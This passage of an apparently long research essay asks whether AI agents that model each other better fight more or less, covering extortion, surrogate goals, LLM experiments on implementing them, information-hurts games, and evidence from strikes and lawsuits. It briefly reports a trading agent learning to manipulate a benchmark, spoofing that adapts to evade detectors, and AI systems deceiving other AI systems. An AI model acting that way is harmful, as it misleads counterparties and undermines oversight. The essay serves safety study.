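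Criminal extortion works in much the same way. A kidnapper needs a hostage whose family has the money and cares enough to pay. A ransomware gang that reads a firm's accounts before naming a price can ask for nearly as much as the firm would give. Neither wants a refusal, but Schelling notes that a hostage returned unharmed after the family pays is still the victim of a violent business. He also suggests, though he calls the idea perhaps impractical, that the law should confine a hostage's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurs, so that the kidnapper has nobody to send demands to.

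These cases make it plausible that threateners use what they know about their targets, but they are much weaker evidence that better knowledge leads to more destruction. Schelling chose them to explain how coercion works, and many successful threats leave no damage to count. Denmark, for example, was almost unharmed in the Second World War by European standards because it submitted. The targets were also people, firms and governments. An AI system might be harder to frighten than a parent, or easier to threaten because a rival could read its values directly.

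### Giving the threatener something harmless to threaten

A target could respond by hiding its values, but an AI system may be unable to, or may need to be transparent for other reasons. In the most developed reply to the threat argument, the agent changes what it cares about and lets the threatener know exactly what that is. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's page *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016. Tobias Baumann coined the term "surrogate goals" a year later.

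In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice wants money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can extort her by threatening to kill her. Alice gives herself an extra goal of preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. She cares about this so much that Bob can get just as much money by threatening to make the sphere. If she refuses and he carries out that threat, he makes the sphere and Alice stays alive.

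In the ten-asset example, the target's owner could add an eleventh asset that is worthless to the owner but that the owner's AI agent treats as worth 100. If this asset also costs 5 to destroy and the threatener targets it instead, the threatener's average gain is still 17.5, but expected destruction falls from 10.5 to 0.5, which is just the threatener's expense. The owner still loses 18 on average in payments. Baumann says that surrogate goals don't stop extortion from transferring resources, and that they could be combined with other defenses.

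This defense against well-informed threateners works only if they know enough about the agent to believe that it really cares about the surrogate goal. Otherwise they will threaten the original goal. Baumann suggests that a threatener might check by running a faithful simulation of the agent, which a human target could hardly offer.

Without such access, a threatener would mostly judge an agent's values by its behavior. Baumann argues in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that this makes an ideal surrogate goal hard to demonstrate. People can see that Alice wants to live because she spends much of her time avoiding death, but an ideal surrogate goal never affects what she does unless somebody threatens it. She could spend some money on preventing platinum spheres to prove her sincerity, but that money would be wasted.

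The surrogate also has to be about as attractive to threaten as the original goal. If it is less attractive, Bob will ignore it or may punish Alice for adopting it. If it is more attractive, Alice will face more extortion. With perfect information, she could make the sphere slightly easier to threaten than her life, and Bob would switch. In practice, Bob knows better than she does how difficult each threat would be for him to carry out.

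Baumann's 2019 model quantifies the effect of this uncertainty. The threatener's payoff from carrying out each kind of threat varies randomly around an average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the averages are equal, the threatener prefers the surrogate only half the time. If the surrogate's average is higher by 2, the threatener chooses it about 92% of the time, but the target's expected loss of bargaining power is more than three and a half times as large as when the averages are equal. Accepting that larger loss may still be worthwhile when an executed threat would be catastrophic.

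### Harmless substitutes for war

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) extend the idea beyond extortion in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off as before, without anyone having to predict how the bargaining would have gone.

Their main example is a dispute between two countries over a desert that contains oil. Each sends a representative, who either demands the desert with an army or holds back. If both demand it, they go to war and each country gets −3. If only one does, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. The two governments agree to send their representatives without armies, but to reward them as though clashing demands still led to war. The representatives face the same incentives as before, so they should make the same demands. When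 the demands clash, each country now gets 1 instead of −3.

In the game's only symmetric equilibrium, each representative makes the demand a quarter of the time. War would then occur in one case out of 16, and each country's expected payoff would be 0.75, which the agreement raises to 1. Oesterheld and Conitzer do not rely on such a calculation, because their method works even when nobody knows how often the representatives would clash.

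Some games have no harmless outcome to replace the war. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show that payments between the players help. In their version of Chicken, a crash is worth −9 to each driver. The drivers agree to play a substitute game on paper and act on the result. If both choose "dare" on paper, they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve, so this outcome is worth −2 to each on average. Side payments adjust the other outcomes so that the incentives keep the same structure and nobody is worse off. On randomly generated games, adding payments made such improvements substantially more common and larger. The players must jointly bind themselves to the arrangement before they play.

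A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk discusses why agents might still turn down a safe Pareto improvement. An agent that expects failed bargaining to be harmless may demand more, much as an insured driver may take more risks. Its counterpart may foresee this and refuse to take part. The agenda argues that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that set its demands first could set them recklessly, knowing that only its successor would care about threats against the surrogate goal. Developers could also accidentally rule out surrogate goals, for example by forbidding an AI system ever to change its values without human approval.

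### Tests with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models a surrogate goal of preventing threateners from burning their own money. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with three versions of a threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumors about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own cash. The third version in each scenario is a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

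The aim was to make a model respond to the burning of money exactly as it would have responded to the ordinary threat. If it gave in to the rumors 40% of the time, it should give in to the burning 40% of the time. Oesterheld and colleagues compared four methods:

- A single prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, meaning further training on examples, taught GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats the way a model answers ordinary ones.
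- A three-step program asked a model whether the text contained a surrogate threat, had it rewrite any such threat as an ordinary one, and then asked for a response to the rewritten version.
- A variant of the three-step program used a model that had been fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The three-step program makes each request in a fresh conversation, so the model that decides whether to pay isn't told that the original threat was to burn money. If it were, it might reason that its user wouldn't really be harmed and refuse to pay, and the surrogate would then stop working as a target.

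Oesterheld and colleagues sampled 20 answers per scenario and measured the squared difference between the rates of giving in. Fine-tuning came closest to the goal, the three-step program was a close second, and the single prompt did much worse. The ranking was the same across the models they tested. Fine-tuning and the three-step program also left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged.

They then used 1,216 further scenarios to test whether burning money had started to affect the models' choices when nobody was making a threat. An agent with this problem might waste its user's resources campaigning against an art installation that burns banknotes. The three-step program changed the models' choices by at most 1–5%, depending on the model, and fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. The single prompt changed them by a little over 5% when the model could reason before answering and by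 more than 10% when it had to answer at once. It also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard capability tests, apparently because the model refused more questions. The other methods had little or no effect on those scores.

The experiments used models that were well out of date by the time the paper appeared. The fine-tuning was done in April 2024, and GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite threats so often that its three-step results cover only 55 of the 101 scenarios. In preliminary tests, some models never gave in to threats, and even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, so Oesterheld and colleagues wrote detailed instructions to produce more varied and sensible behavior. The results therefore provide little evidence about how an AI agent would respond to extortion without such instructions.

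The models also had only two options, giving in or refusing. A real target might answer a smear campaign with its own advertising, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent response to burning money would be. More importantly, no agent in the experiments chose which threat to make. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents could extract with each kind of threat. A threatener facing the three-step program would also need to verify the whole program, because the language model inside it has no surrogate goal of its own.

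## The case that the effect depends on who learns what: games in which information hurts

The third view holds that no general rule links information to peace, and that learning more can even leave agents worse off. Optimists and pessimists about modeling, by contrast, each expect better knowledge to have a consistent effect, either to reduce conflict or to increase it.

Free information can hurt a player in a game, but it can't make someone who acts alone worse off, because they can always ignore it. Suppose a person wins $6 for guessing the color of a card, which is equally likely to be red or black. A blind guess is worth $3 on average, and a guess after looking at the card is worth $6. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) recounts a 1953 result by the statistician David Blackwell. He showed that one source of information is at least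 as good as another for every such decision if and only if adding noise to the first would reproduce the second.

A player can ignore what she has learned, but the other players may still treat her differently because they know she learned it.

### One card, five results

Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *I Don't Want to Know !*, use a series of examples to show that information in a game can help everyone, only the player who gets it, only the player who doesn't get it, or nobody.

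Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel retell one of the group's examples. Two players guess the color of a card. Player 1 guesses aloud, and then player 2 guesses. If they name the same color, each gets $2, whether or not they are right. If they name different colors, the one who is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, player 2 does best by naming a different color from player 1, and each expects $3. When both have seen it, both name the true color and get $2 each.

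If both know that the card is red, these are their payoffs, with player 1's first:

| | Player 2 says red | Player 2 says black |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 says red | 2, 2 | 6, 0 |
| Player 1 says black | 0, 6 | 2, 2 |

Each player does better by saying "red," whatever the other says. Both would rather toss a coin for the right to say it, which would be worth $3 each on average. But the loser would then have to name a color he knew to be wrong, and he would break his promise to do so unless something bound him to it. While neither player could see the card, their ignorance had the same effect as a binding agreement, so looking at the card created a commitment problem.

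The results are different if only one player looks:

| Who has seen the card | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3 | 3 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |
| Only player 1, and player 2 knows it | 2 | 2 |
| Only player 1, and player 2 doesn't know it | 6 | 0 |
| Only player 2 | 1 | 4 |

If player 2 knows that player 1 has looked, she copies his guess, and his knowledge costs each of them a dollar. If he looks in secret, she names the other color as before, and he wins $6 every time. If only player 2 has looked, she names the true color, and player 1 matches her half the time by luck and otherwise gets nothing.

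In *The positive value of information*, Neyman (1991) argues that such comparisons should treat both situations as parts of a single larger game, instead of comparing equilibria of two different games, as is usual. He shows that a player whose information improves, while everyone else's stays the same, cannot be worse off in equilibrium. The card game fits this result, since player 1 lost a dollar by looking only because player 2 knew he had looked.

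Neyman's result protects only the player who learns. It also gives agents a reason to study their rivals secretly, which could lead to the kind of war described earlier, where B mistakes a well-informed demand for a bluff.

In the oddest case, information helps only the player who doesn't get it. Suppose A and B can share 100 points if their demands total 100 or less, and otherwise get nothing. A can demand 50 or 80, and B can demand 50 or 20.

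| | B demands 50 | B demands 20 |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 20 |
| A demands 80 | 0, 0 | 80, 20 |

If neither A nor B sees the other's demand, the natural result is an even split of the 100 points. If A knows that B will see A's demand before choosing, A demands 80, and B can only take 20 or get nothing. B's extra knowledge therefore shifts 30 points from B to A.

### When more information is safe

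Information reliably helps in two kinds of games. One is the zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel prove for a broad class of these games that more information cannot hurt the player who receives it. Bassan and colleagues add that the players must start from the same beliefs, and that if the game is even slightly non-zero-sum or the beliefs differ even slightly, a player may prefer not to know. Costly conflict can't occur in a zero-sum game anyway, because no outcome is better for both sides than another.

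The same group described the other kind in *Positive value of information in games*. If one combination of payoffs is the best available for every player, given the information they have, then that combination is an equilibrium result, and no equilibrium with less information gives any player more. The group also shows that this condition is hard to relax, because for any set of possible payoffs without a single best point for everyone, one can construct a game in which some player prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more.

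Bargaining never meets this condition. In the example with the prize of 100, A's favorite peaceful division gives A 70, while B's favorite gives A only 50. The two sides in any dispute over how to divide something prefer different divisions, so neither guarantee applies to the conflicts that matter here. Information can help or hurt in these conflicts, depending on the details.

### Knowing the facts but not the opponent

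An agent can also understand a situation perfectly without understanding the other agent in it. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, describe a game in which the better-informed player earns less. Two players decide whether to invest in a project whose quality is −1, 0.75 or 2, with equal probability. (The middle value can be anything between 0.5 and 1.) If both invest, each gets the project's quality. A player who invests alone gets 1 less than that, and a player who stays out gets nothing.

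Player 1 knows the quality exactly. Player 2 sees only a signal that is "bad" when the quality is −1, "good" when it is 2, and equally likely to be either when it is 0.75. In the only equilibrium, player 2 invests after a good signal, and player 1 invests unless the quality is −1.

The two players earn the same except when the quality is 0.75. Player 1 then invests without knowing what player 2 has seen. Half the time, player 2 also invests and both get 0.75. The other half, player 1 invests alone and loses 0.25. At this quality, player 1 averages 0.25 and player 2 averages 0.375.

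Awaya and Krishna prove that the same thing can happen when quality varies continuously. They distinguish this from the claim that information hurts the player who has it, because they compare two players in one game and do not ask what player 1 would earn with less knowledge. Player 1 would benefit from a better model of player 2. If player 1 could also see player 2's signal, it would stay out whenever player 2 did, and it would also average 0.375. Player 2 would lose nothing. So an AI system that knows the facts of a dispute better than its counterpart may still need to predict the counterpart's mistakes.

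### A knowledge curse

In *A knowledge curse*, Basu and Weibull (2024) show how useful knowledge can make a whole population poorer. Players in pairs each choose X or Y, and the payoffs depend on the phase of the moon. In phase 1, a player gets 3 more from X than from Y whatever the other player does, and if both choose X, they get 4 each. In phase 2, a player gets 1 more from Y than from X. If both choose X in this phase, they get 102 each. If one switches to Y, that player gets 103 and the other gets 1. If both switch, they get 2 each.

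Players who can't tell the phases apart always choose X, because a gain of 3 half the time outweighs a loss of 1 the other half. They average 53. Once both players know the phase, they choose X in phase 1 and Y in phase 2, and their average falls to 3.

A player who learns to read the moon gains half a point, however many others have already learned, while its partner loses 50.5. Everyone eventually learns if the penalty for learning is less than half a point, but if it is larger, everyone stays ignorant and keeps earning 53 points.

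Ignorance can also survive if informed players tend to meet each other. With these payoffs, ignorant players do better if an informed player is only about one percentage point more likely than an ignorant one to meet an informed partner.

Basu and Weibull do not claim that new knowledge usually has this effect. They chose the payoffs to make the loss dramatic, and their players learn about the moon, not about each other. But an agent that models its counterparts can learn the same kind of fact, which is in which dealings it would gain from betrayal. Without that knowledge, it may cooperate every time because cooperation is better for it on average.

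### People who choose not to look

Experiments show that people can learn to avoid harmful information, but slowly. In *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, Poulsen (2008) had students at the University of Copenhagen play 15 rounds, with changing partners, of a version of the game in which A and B share 100 points. Players could demand any whole number of points. In one treatment, B decided before each round whether to see A's demand, and A learned what B had decided.

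B refused to look in 382 of 540 rounds. In those rounds, both players usually demanded 50, agreed 93% of the time, and earned an average of about 46 points each. In the other 158 rounds, A demanded an average of 63, and they agreed only 76% of the time. B's average fell to 31 points. A's average hardly changed, because the rounds without agreement, in which it earned nothing, canceled out its gains from larger demands.

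The students who chose to look may have differed from those who refused, so a somewhat fairer comparison is with another treatment in which B always saw A's demand. Players in that treatment agreed 84% of the time, still well below 93%.

Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, analyze the same experiment over time. At first, fewer than 40% of B players refused to look at A's demand, but toward the end more than 85% did. Refusing helped B only when A knew about it. When A could not observe B's decision, only 18% of B players refused on average, and those who did fared badly. In those cases A demanded about 60 and B about 49, and together they earned only 45 of the 100 points.

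Game theory predicted that B would earn fewer points after seeing A's demand, but not that the players would disagree more often. A player who cared only about points would accept whatever A left. But many students asked for more than that, which gave both players nothing, and they did this more often as A's demands grew. If AI agents accepted what was left, B's knowledge would shift points to A without reducing the total. It would also cause costly conflict if the agents punished greedy demands as the students did.

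Kandel, Mugerman and Winter (2025), in *Strategic commitment to forgo information*, later studied ignorance about the game itself. They showed each pair of participants two games and let each person choose whether to find out, for free, which one they would play. Before the game began, they told each participant what the other had chosen. The two games were both of common interest in one setting, both of conflicting interest in another, and one of each in a third. Participants recognized that staying ignorant could make their counterpart more cooperative, and their tendency to avoid information matched what theory predicts for rational players.

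Information can make agents worse off without causing costly conflict. Jamison and Karlan, in *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, found that bidders in an experimental auction earned more when they did not know each other's valuations than when these were common knowledge. Knowing the valuations made them bid harder against each other. In an ordinary auction, the seller would receive the money the bidders lost, so nothing would be destroyed.

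### When a little knowledge is worse than none

In the games so far, players have either known a fact or not known it. Real agents usually have partial knowledge of each other, which can be more dangerous than full knowledge or none.

In the bargaining example, A demands 90 only if it thinks B is weak with probability above 0.5, because a resolute B would fight over that demand. Suppose A puts the probability at 0.4. It then makes the safe demand of 70, and there is no war.

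Now suppose A has a test that identifies B's type correctly with probability s, whichever type B is. The probability that B is weak and the test reads "weak" is 0.4s. The probability that B is resolute and the test wrongly reads "weak" is 0.6(1 − s). After a "weak" reading, A should demand 90 if the first probability is larger, which is true when s is above 0.6. War then occurs whenever a resolute B gets a "weak" reading, with probability 0.6(1 − s).

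| Accuracy of A's test | Chance of war | A's average payoff | B's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| 65% | 21% | 71 | 24.8 |
| 80% | 12% | 74 | 23.6 |
| 95% | 3% | 77 | 22.4 |
| 100% | 0 | 78 | 22 |

These numbers are illustrative. When the test's accuracy passes 60%, the chance of war jumps from zero to almost 24%, then falls steadily as the test improves. An 80% accurate test causes war in 12% of cases, while there is no war under either complete ignorance or perfect knowledge.

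A has made no mistake so far. Its payoff rises as the test's accuracy improves past 60%, so it has a reason to obtain even a mediocre test. At 65% accuracy, A gains 1 while B loses more than 5. But A can also harm itself if it overestimates the test's accuracy. Suppose the test is right only 55% of the time but A believes it is right 80% of the time. A will then demand 90 after every "weak" reading, war will occur 27% of the time, and A will average 69, less than it would get with no test.

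The same test can prevent wars. If B is weak with probability 0.6, an uninformed A fights 40% of the time, as before. With an 80% accurate test, A demands 70 after a "resolute" reading and fights only 8% of the time. So whether the test makes war more or less likely depends on what A believed before using it. A "weak" reading can lead A to risk a larger demand when it had thought B was probably resolute, while a "resolute" reading can lead A to demand less when it had thought B was probably weak.

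In a model with many types of B, the risk would not jump from zero, because A's best demand would usually carry some risk already. The example also lets A make only one demand. A resolute B might be able to prove that a "weak" reading is false, but here too it would gain nothing by doing so.

A mediator who wanted peace and had such a test would therefore need to know A's beliefs before deciding whether to share the result. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls this kind of problem information design, which means choosing what to reveal to whom to influence behavior. It warns that the problem can be too hard to compute even in simple cases with several agents. Taneva and Wiseman (2025), in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, add that agents may publicly refuse to look at information they are offered. A designer who overlooks this can get results very different from those intended,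 even when trying to do the best for the agents.

### Small improvements and perfect ones

Clifton warns that small steps toward perfect disclosure and commitment could make conflict worse, and the noisy test above is a concrete example. The only direct support he cites is the Center on Long-Term Risk's internal game-theoretic modeling, so the example is useful mainly for showing that the mechanism is possible.

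*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) finds something similar for credibility. A challenger decides whether to test a defender whose resolve it does not know. The defender can take a public stand that carries a penalty for backing down, which political scientists call an audience cost. If the penalty is too small, an irresolute defender can take the same stand as a resolute one. The challenger then sometimes tests a defender that it thinks may be bluffing but that is in fact resolute, and war follows. If the penalty is so large that it commits even an irresolute defender to fight, some challenges that would have ended with the defender giving way become wars instead.

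War is less likely if the cost reveals whether the defender is resolute without forcing an irresolute defender to fight. Taking the stand is then no more likely to lead to war than "burning money," which means paying a visible cost that does not affect the later choice between fighting and backing down. So making a threat more believable can reduce or increase the risk of war, depending on the level of credibility.

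Some recent theory also supports the optimists. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (2026) models disputes in which each party must decide how long to persist at the risk of disaster. Parties that understand more accurately what they stand to gain are more likely to reach peace, if the average stakes stay the same. Raising the stakes makes peace less likely, because parties with more to win hold out longer.

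If the parties start out equally well informed, a small improvement in just one party's information also makes peace more likely, though by exactly half as much as when both improve. If they start out unequally informed, a small improvement on one side can make peace less likely. These results are more encouraging for AI systems that learn at the same pace than for a pair in which one has an advantage. But the model covers knowledge of what is at stake, and knowledge of an opponent's weaknesses could have a different effect.

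Some of these problems might disappear if AI systems could model each other almost perfectly, but becoming more capable may not be enough to get them to that point. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* argues that general advances in AI may not solve bargaining failures under private information, because these failures result from the agents' strategic incentives rather than from a lack of ability. An opponent that gains by seeming resolute will use its new abilities to seem resolute, which may keep agents' models of each other noisy for a long time.

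### Does better modeling favor the defender?

If both sides of a dispute get better at understanding each other, it matters which side benefits more. One argument is that theory of mind favors defense over offense. A defender only has to recognize that another agent is hostile, and can then stop dealing with it or warn others. An attacker has to deceive its target and keep adapting the deception as the target responds, which seems harder.

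Financial markets provide some evidence for this. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes work by Wang and Wellman on spoofing, which misleads other traders about the state of the market. They found that a spoofing strategy could adapt to evade a series of improving detectors, but became less effective as it did so. The report also describes a trading agent that Shearer and colleagues trained to maximize profit, which learned to manipulate a financial benchmark. It warns that more sophisticated forms of spoofing could still emerge.

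The argument is strongest when an attacker has to look harmless. Coercion doesn't require this, since a threatener states its demand openly. In the example with ten assets, the threatener only needed to recognize which one the target valued, so its task should be no harder than the defender's. Recognizing the threat also doesn't protect the target, because the target still has to meet the demand or risk losing the asset.

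Detecting hostile agents can also cause conflict. Suppose one agent in a hundred is hostile, and a detector classifies both hostile and harmless agents correctly 95% of the time. Among 10,000 agents, it would flag 95 of the 100 hostile ones and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about five out of six flagged agents would be harmless. These false alarms do little damage if the defender responds by asking for more evidence before it trades, but if it retaliates or attacks first, most of its targets will be harmless.

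The argument also assumes that the agent inventing a trick and the agent trying to spot it are equally capable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that differences in model size and training data may make it easier for one AI system to deceive another. Even if spotting a trick is easier in principle than inventing one, a small company's purchasing agent may still be fooled by a much more capable seller.

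## How much costly conflict comes from ignorance? Evidence from strikes and lawsuits

If ignorance causes costly conflict, people should fight more when they know less about each other, and stop as they learn more. Strikes and lawsuits are a good way to test this because they are common and well documented. They are also costly conflicts, since the two sides could have agreed on the same terms at the start and avoided the expense.

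### Three models of a strike

*Strategic Bargaining Models and Interpretation of Strike Data* (Kennan and Wilson, 1989) compares three kinds of bargaining model (screening, signaling and attrition) with strike data from Canada and the United States. In all three, strikes happen because at least one side lacks information, but the models differ in who lacks it and how they learn.

In a screening model, the uninformed side makes the demands. Suppose a union doesn't know whether its employer is profitable or struggling. Over the life of the contract, the union members' work is worth 100 to a profitable firm and 50 to a struggling one. The union thinks there is a 60% chance the firm is profitable. A strike would destroy 30% of that value.

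The union opens by demanding 65. A profitable firm accepts and keeps 35. If it refused, the union would take it for a struggling firm and lower the demand to 50, but after the strike the firm would keep only 70% of the other 50, which is also 35, so it gains nothing by refusing. A struggling firm can't afford 65, so it sits through the strike and settles at 50. The union gets 53 on average, compared with 50 if it had demanded 50 at the start, so it accepts a 40% chance of a strike. This is the same risk-return trade-off as before, except that the fight ends once the union has learned from the firm's refusal that it is struggling.

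In a signaling model, the informed side reveals what it knows through its own actions. The firm chooses how long to hold out before making an offer, and a long wait signals that business is bad. A profitable firm loses more from each idle day, so it would rather pay a high wage now than imitate a struggling firm.

When a strike is modeled as a war of attrition, neither side knows how long the other can last. Both hold out without bargaining until one accepts the other's terms in full. Maynard Smith introduced the war of attrition in 1974 to describe animals fighting over territory.

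| Model | Who lacks information | What happens during the strike | Wage after a longer strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | The union | The union lowers its demand | Lower |
| Signaling | The union | The firm waits before making an offer | Lower |
| Attrition | Both sides | Each waits for the other to give in | One side's original terms |

Screening and signaling models predict more and longer strikes when the union is less certain how much the firm can pay. Wars of attrition should last longest when the stakes are high and the two sides look evenly matched.

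### Do unions strike more when they know less?

*An Empirical Test of an Asymmetric Information Model of Strikes* (Tracy, 1986) tested the prediction about uncertainty on US manufacturing contract negotiations from 1973 to 1977, each covering at least 1,000 workers. Because no one had measured how uncertain the unions were, Tracy used the volatility of each firm's share price as a proxy, assuming that if investors found a firm's future hard to predict, its union did too. Tracy excluded prices from the last six months before each contract expired so that speculation about the negotiations would not affect the measure.

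When volatility was one standard deviation higher, a strike was nearly three percentage points more likely, and strikes lasted about eight days longer. These effects are sizable, given that about 15% of the negotiations led to a strike and the average strike lasted 50 days.

Tracy then split the volatility into a part that came from movements in the whole stock market and a part specific to the firm. A firm's managers probably can't predict the national economy better than a union can, but they may well know more about their own orders and costs. If unions strike to find out what managers know, firm-specific volatility should matter more, and it did. Its effect on the likelihood of a strike was more than twice as large as that of market-wide volatility, and only firm-specific volatility was associated with longer strikes. The pattern held, somewhat more weakly, when Tracy compared firms within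 the same industry.

This is the best evidence from strikes that ignorance causes conflict, but it has not held up everywhere. A later survey, *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes* (Cramton and Tracy, 2002), reports that volatile firms had more disputes in the United States from 1970 to 1981, but not from 1982 to 1989. One possible reason is that union members became more afraid of losing their jobs to replacements after President Reagan fired the air traffic controllers in August 1981. The American pattern was reversed in Japan, where disputes were more common when uncertainty about the whole economy was high and less common when uncertainty about the particular industry was high.

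Other influences on strikes were at least as strong. In Tracy's sample, a 4% rise in local employment relative to its trend made a strike about five percentage points more likely, probably because strikers could find temporary work. The survey also describes McConnell's study of President Nixon's wage and price controls. The first stage of the controls reduced the strike rate by nearly five percentage points, in a sample where 13.8% of negotiations led to a strike. The controls gave unions no new information about their employers, but they limited what a union could ask for, so more firms could accept the first demand.

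### What happens to wages after a strike

In the screening example, a firm that endures a strike pays 50 instead of 65. If strikes reveal which firms are struggling, wages should be lower after a strike than without one, and lower still after a long strike.

In *Strikes and Wages*, Card (1990) found no systematic relation between wages and strikes in a large sample of Canadian labor contracts. The sample was good enough to show other influences on pay. Wages were lower where regional unemployment was high, and higher where the industry's selling prices were high. Using American data, McConnell found that wages fell as strikes lengthened, but only by about 3% per 100 days.

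Cramton and Tracy argue that whether wages rise or fall as a strike goes on is a poor test of the theory. If the workers are the ones with a secret, such as savings or other jobs, then a long strike shows that they can hold out, and the wage should rise. The wage can also rise when only the firm has a secret. A firm with a full warehouse loses little in the first month of a strike but a great deal once the warehouse is empty, so its bargaining position weakens over time. These points reconcile the theory with Card's result, but they also make it harder to refute, because it is now consistent with wages that rise, fall or stay the same.

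Card's results on strike rates also fit poorly with the idea that strikes come from ignorance. If a strike would destroy more value when business is good, both sides should try harder to avoid one then. Tracy found fewer strikes when employment in the firm's industry was above trend, as this predicts, but Card found more strikes when the industry's selling prices rose.

### Most labor disputes are not strikes

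American workers whose contract has expired can keep working on the old terms while talks continue. Cramton and Tracy (1992), in *Strikes and Holdouts in Wage Bargaining*, call this a holdout. They examined 5,002 negotiations from 1970 to 1989, each covering at least 1,000 workers. Disputes arose in 57% of the negotiations, with strikes in 10% and holdouts in 47%. A holdout wastes less than a strike, but it still causes losses because workers may do only what the contract requires and customers may delay orders until they know there will be no strike.

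The share of negotiations that ended in a dispute varied much less from year to year than the share that ended in a strike. Most of the variation in strikes came from unions switching between striking and holding out (continuing to work at the old wage). They struck more often when unemployment was falling and when inflation had eroded the old wage, which made holding out less attractive. So private information may explain why talks fail, while each side's alternatives determine how destructive the failure is.

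Cramton and Tracy built a signaling model to fit these figures. If the value of the workers' labor to the firm can be anything within 7% of its average, the model produces disputes in 52% of negotiations, lasting 32 days on average. The real figures were 57% and 37 days. In the model, a firm at the bottom of the range would hold out for about nine weeks to prove that the value is that low.

The match is less impressive than it looks, because they chose the 7% to fit the data and because the model predicts disputes in more than half of negotiations however small the uncertainty is. Less uncertainty makes disputes shorter but not rare. In the Cramton and Tracy survey, however, a one-off cost of starting a dispute, equal to about 1% of the amount at stake, halves the predicted dispute rate. An AI agent that could start and stop disputes at almost no cost might therefore have many small ones.

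The model also implies that a firm reveals its profitability just as quickly in a holdout as in a strike that costs 100 times as much per day. Each day of delay hurts the firm 100 times more in the strike, but the wage cut it can win by waiting is also 100 times larger, so it waits equally long. If this is right, making a dispute less destructive per day reduces the total loss without making the parties learn more slowly. The result assumes that a dispute destroys the same fraction of value at every firm, which will not always be true.

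### Suing to find out

A patient injured in a hospital usually knows how bad the injury is but often can't tell whether anyone was negligent. Farber and White (1990), in *Medical Malpractice*, studied 252 claims against a single large hospital that began in 1977 or later and were over by the end of 1989. The hospital had asked medical experts for internal reports judging the care in each case, which the patients' lawyers had no right to see. Farber and White could therefore compare what the hospital knew with how each case ended.

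| Experts' view of the care | Dropped or dismissed | Settled | Tried to a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 66% | 24% | 9% |
| Unclear | 27% | 69% | 4% |
| Bad | 10% | 89% | 1% |

The outcomes closely matched the experts' reports, even though the patients hadn't seen them. This happened because a lawsuit forces the hospital to hand over the patient's records and later lets each side question the other's witnesses. The records might show that a nurse gave too large a dose, or that nobody noticed a failed monitor for hours. If they showed no such mistake, the patient usually dropped the claim.

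Farber and White argue that many of these suits were sensible when the patients filed them, even though they looked baseless in hindsight. They estimate that even a claim for a temporary injury was worth about $14,000 on average to a patient who didn't know how good the care had been, which is much more than filing cost. On this account, patients sue because they don't know how good their care was, and the dispute ends when they find out, usually well before a trial. The speed of learning also mattered. Among suits in local courts, about 60% of those with clearly good or bad care ended before the compulsory mediation stage, compared with about a third of those in which the experts were unsure.

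Better-informed patients might sue more or less overall. Those who received good care could avoid a lawsuit, but some who would otherwise never sue might discover that they have a strong case. The study covers only people who made a claim, so it can't show which effect would be larger.

The amount of money at stake also explains less than expected about which patients dropped their cases. Patients with severe injuries could expect far larger settlements, so they should have been more reluctant to drop a doubtful case. But once Farber and White took the quality of care into account, the severity of the injury made no significant difference to whether patients dropped their cases.

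The 13 cases that went to a verdict are harder to explain. The hospital won all 13, and its own experts had judged the care good in nine. These cases looked much like those other patients had dropped. Farber and White suggest that such trials are mistakes by patients who should have given up, but 13 trials are too few to show why these patients persisted.

### When both sides have the same evidence

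One possible reason is self-serving bias, the tendency to read evidence in one's own favor. Suppose a patient would receive $100,000 if the hospital lost at trial, and a trial would cost each side $10,000. Both have read the same file, and neither has any private information. The patient sees a 65% chance of winning and so expects to net $55,000 from a trial. The hospital puts the patient's chance at 40%, so it expects a trial to cost it $50,000 in total. They can't settle, because the least the patient would accept is more than the most the hospital would pay.

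If both sides had put the chance at 50%, they would both have accepted any payment between $40,000 and $60,000. More disclosure might not help, because each side could read the new evidence in its own favor. An AI system might have a similar problem if its training or instructions led it to argue for one side and it came to believe its own arguments.

The malpractice cases offer a partial test of whether shared evidence is enough to resolve a dispute. Before a trial in a local court, a panel of three lawyers heard a short version of each side's case and proposed a payment. Both sides then had the same neutral estimate, yet in most cases at least one side rejected the proposal. Patients accepted half of the proposals, and the hospital accepted a little over a third. When the two sides rejected the panel's figure and settled later, the settlement averaged less than 70% of that figure.

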